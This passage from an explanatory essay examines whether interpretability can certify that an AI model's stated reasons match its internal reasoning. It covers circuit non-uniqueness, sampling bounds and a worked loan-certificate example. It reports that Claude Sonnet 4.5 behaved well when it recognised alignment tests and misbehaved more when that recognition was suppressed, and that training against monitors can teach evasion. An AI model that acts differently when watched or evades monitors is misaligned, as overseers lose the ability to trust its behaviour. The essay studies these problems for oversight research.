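Interpretability tools also improve, which can make earlier readings look unreliable. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a revised Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original July version averages over many text positions with equal weight, including some noisy enough to corrupt the average. The new version groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They describe the work as preliminary, but an expert who had certified a model with the July version would now have reason to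 repeat the tests.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even true findings about a network may support several explanations of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to examine completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every circuit, or subset of neurons and connections that links input to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or some 45,500 explanations in all.

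The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two different methods of computing XOR and using interchange interventions to look for each in the network. Both methods reached 100% accuracy, with 159 such placements in total. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't prove that a network uses one method rather than another. The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network but fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once. Real language models are large and learn many tasks, so it is hard to tell which effect would dominate.

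The score also depends on how freely the researcher may translate activations into the variables of the explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation's complexity, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. In their experiments, they matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a complex enough translation, the match was 100% accurate.

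Restricting translations to linear ones, which only scale, rotate and add activations, prevents this. But models seem to store some information in ways that a linear translation can't read, so the restriction may hide a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle this trade-off. An expert can at least set a limit on the translation's complexity beforehand and run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores as well, the score comes from the translation rather than from anything the network learned.

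#### Large circuits with little in common

The same problem appears in trained language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete the Mary and John sentences, and penalised each search for reusing connections that an earlier one had found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections between the model's parts. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, yet they shared only 96 connections, about 4% of their combined total. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in all of them.

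Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms but is still meaningful and causally relevant. Their experiment shows convincingly that searching for a circuit does not yield a unique answer. It is weaker evidence that the intact model uses all the circuits found at once, because switching off 96% of a network's connections puts it in a state that never occurs in use.

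Some of the variety among the circuits also comes from a loose success criterion, which only required a circuit to rank the right name above the wrong one. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under this kind of criterion, but by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

An expert who tests a model's parts by removing them one at a time can also wrongly conclude that important parts are unimportant. The researchers identified three connections that could do most of the task alone. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

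#### Different neurons, same reason

For an expert comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal reasoning, the most useful reply is that stated reasons are much less detailed than circuits. Yavuz's second experiment illustrates this. He asked three small models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the unstated middle step is Simba. He then copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run that asked only for the main character, and the models answered Simba instead. He did the same with similar two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons.

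A few neurons were usually enough to change the model's preference. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer and 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Either subset of neurons supports the same explanation, that the model was pushed back to the middle step, but it would be wrong to report that four particular neurons were *the* cause of the switch. Values from an unrelated question also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so some of the effect was plain disruption, which weakens this explanation. In the triangle case, an expert who found two separate routes from the planted total to the 32 would still conclude that the model copied.

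Méloux and colleagues discuss a more general version of this reply, the pragmatic view that an explanation needs only to predict the model's behaviour and help people control it, and that several explanations may do this equally well. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

The reply fails when two explanations predict the same answers in every tested case but different answers elsewhere. Adding the sides and copying the planted total both give 30 if the planted total is correct. An expert who tested only such prompts could certify that the model adds when it actually copies, and the model would then answer 32 when a user's prompt contained that wrong total. So an expert doesn't need a unique explanation, but must have tested the cases where the stated reason and its serious rivals predict different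 answers.

### What 300 clean answers show

Suppose an expert checks 300 answers chosen at random and finds no mismatch. If a share m of all answers has a mismatch and the check catches a share c of those, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − cm)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − cm)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 ÷ (cn)

With 300 answers, the limit is 3 ÷ 300 = 1% if the check is perfect and 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300) = 1.25% if it catches 80% of mismatches.

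| Random answers checked, none with a mismatch | Limit with a perfect check | Limit if the check catches 80% | Limit if the check catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.0125% | 0.017% |

The 60% column matters because the catch rate is an estimate. If the 80% figure comes from catching 16 of 20 known mismatches, the true rate could plausibly be 60%.

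A limit of 1% is useful for some purposes, but a service that gives a million answers a day could stay within it and still give up to 10,000 misleading explanations daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 with the 80% check would require 37,500 clean answers. If each took three hours of expert work, a modest estimate for an attribution graph, the total would be 112,500 hours, or about 56 years of full-time work for one person. Limits this low are therefore practical only with automated checks.

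Automated checks also raise false alarms, and an expert who uses a second method to dismiss them may mistakenly dismiss a few real mismatches. The catch rate in the formula must therefore cover the whole procedure, including this second step.

The formula also assumes that the sample resembles real use. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a case where that assumption failed. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misconduct dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

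If the true rate were 8%, the chance of seeing no misconduct in 300 random cases would be 0.92³⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. Running more of the same tests would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. The case concerns misconduct rather than faithfulness, and subtracting the direction may have changed the model in other ways. Still, a model that recognises a faithfulness test could mention hints more readily than it would in ordinary work.

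Experts can avoid much of this by sampling from records of real use instead of writing test questions. They would need permission to read users' conversations and would have to count several answers from one conversation as a single case, because those answers tend to share the same faults. Random sampling still offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the rare input that produces a misleading explanation.

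### When the model changes

A finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A certificate for an older Claude model would have been based on the assumption that more of the reasoning passed through the text. A developer would undermine a certificate in the same way by starting to loop some of the model's layers.

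This premise is the easiest to secure, at least for the weights, which a cryptographic hash can identify. The developer's instructions to the model and the software tools it can use also need to be recorded, because changing either can change how the model reaches an answer. Training against a monitor, including one that reads activations, may teach a model to evade the monitor instead of removing the fault. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats this as a design problem for the company's own monitoring.

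### What researchers now expect

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block every jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules) and find out what dangerous knowledge it holds. He also pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, where even a few mistakes could be very harmful. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

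Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, was much less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he does not expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of evaluating or monitoring superintelligent systems. He applies this to every method, so his view is not a reason to trust the chain of thought instead. He thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several defences. His doubts concern superintelligent systems, so interpretability could still support a narrow claim about a present-day model.

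His team changed direction that year. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders' scores for reconstructing activations, without learning whether this made them more useful. Testing them on practical tasks gave clearer answers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders were useful for coming up with explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple probes and steering at detecting or changing a known concept. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

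In the same talk, Nanda describes reverse-engineering a model to "say for sure there's no deception there" as a narrow aim. He suggests instead building a rigorous case for why a model did something suspicious, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, which he considers very tractable. Showing that a model's stated reason for one answer is false takes similar work.

A commenter on the team's post objected to the change, arguing that major scientific advances are nearly impossible to plan by their expected benefits, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. If so, a field that stops aiming for full understanding may be less likely to find the methods that a general certificate would need.

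Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misconduct that models don't mention in their text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team changed its focus partly because reading a model's text may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning internally, and partly because demand for investigations after incidents is growing. It is also continuing basic research into how models reason and generalise.

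These decisions about how to spend researchers' time don't prove that full understanding is impossible. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that more ambitious goals might work with enough time and investment. Anthropic's new priorities still serve Amodei's goal, since detecting most problems doesn't require a complete account of a model. But complete understanding is no longer the main objective of two of the teams best placed to support a general certificate of faithfulness, so it would be unwise to count on having one soon.

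### Certificates with limits

A narrower certificate could be useful now. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications and explain its refusals, and a regulator wants to know whether the explanations hide the influence of an applicant's name or postcode. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the certificate | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most about 1.4% of refusals depended on the applicant's name or postcode without the explanation mentioning it |
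| Scope | Refusals of personal loans, written in English, under the bank's current instructions to the model |
| Model | One version, identified by the hash of its weights |
| Sample | 300 refusals drawn at random from the past three months, with no mismatch found |
| Error rate | The procedure caught 80 of 100 planted mismatches |
| Not covered | Any other hidden influence, and applicants who deliberately try to manipulate the model |
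| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the weights, instructions or tools change |

A second team would create the planted mismatches. It could change only the postcode on an application, run both versions many times and keep the cases where the decision reliably changes but the explanation never mentions the postcode. It would then mix 100 of these cases into the sample without telling the expert which they were. If the expert caught 80 of the 100, the true catch rate would probably be at least 72%, which gives the limit of 3 ÷ (0.72 × 300) ≈ 1.4%.

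These restrictions address most of the weak premises. The expert needs to test only two named influences, not every possible cause, and can separate the stated reason from two rivals without having to prove it is the only explanation. The sample comes from the refusals that the certificate covers, and the hash and expiry date limit the damage if the model changes. The error rate remains the weakest entry because the planted cases involve influences strong enough to change the decision reliably, and the procedure may catch fewer subtle ones. Detectors have often done worse on unfamiliar cases than on those used to develop them.

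The expert could establish much of this certificate without interpretability, by changing the postcode on each sampled application and seeing whether the decision changes. Internal methods would help where editing the application isn't enough. The model might, for example, infer where someone lives from the name of their employer. The expert could use a probe to find the inferred postcode inside the model, then remove it and see whether the decision changes. This would leave the employer's name unaltered, which matters because the name may be a legitimate part of the decision.

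The certificate would support one step in a wider safety argument, which is that staff can use the model's explanations to look for bias by name or postcode. The bank would still need evidence that the decisions are fair, since an explanation can accurately report an unlawful reason. It would also need continuing checks between certificates.

Large developers already combine several kinds of check. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. How much each layer adds depends on how many cases it catches that the others miss. A text reader that misses 30% of mismatches and an internal check that misses 20% will together miss 6% if their errors are independent (0.3 × 0.2), but 20% if the reader also misses everything the internal check misses. A safety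 argument that multiplies error rates therefore needs evidence that the errors are independent.

If an applicant believes that her postcode led to her refusal, the 1.4% limit can't show whether she is right. The bank could keep the exact text of each run and the matching model version for as long as applicants can appeal, so that an expert who doesn't depend on the bank or the developer for future work could replay her run. If the expert found that the postcode had changed the decision, the applicant would have grounds to challenge it, and the regulator would have a reason to reopen the certificate. Even with a perfect check, one mismatch among 300 random refusals would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. But a mismatch found through a complaint isn't part of a random sample, so the expert would need to draw a new sample instead of adding it to the count.
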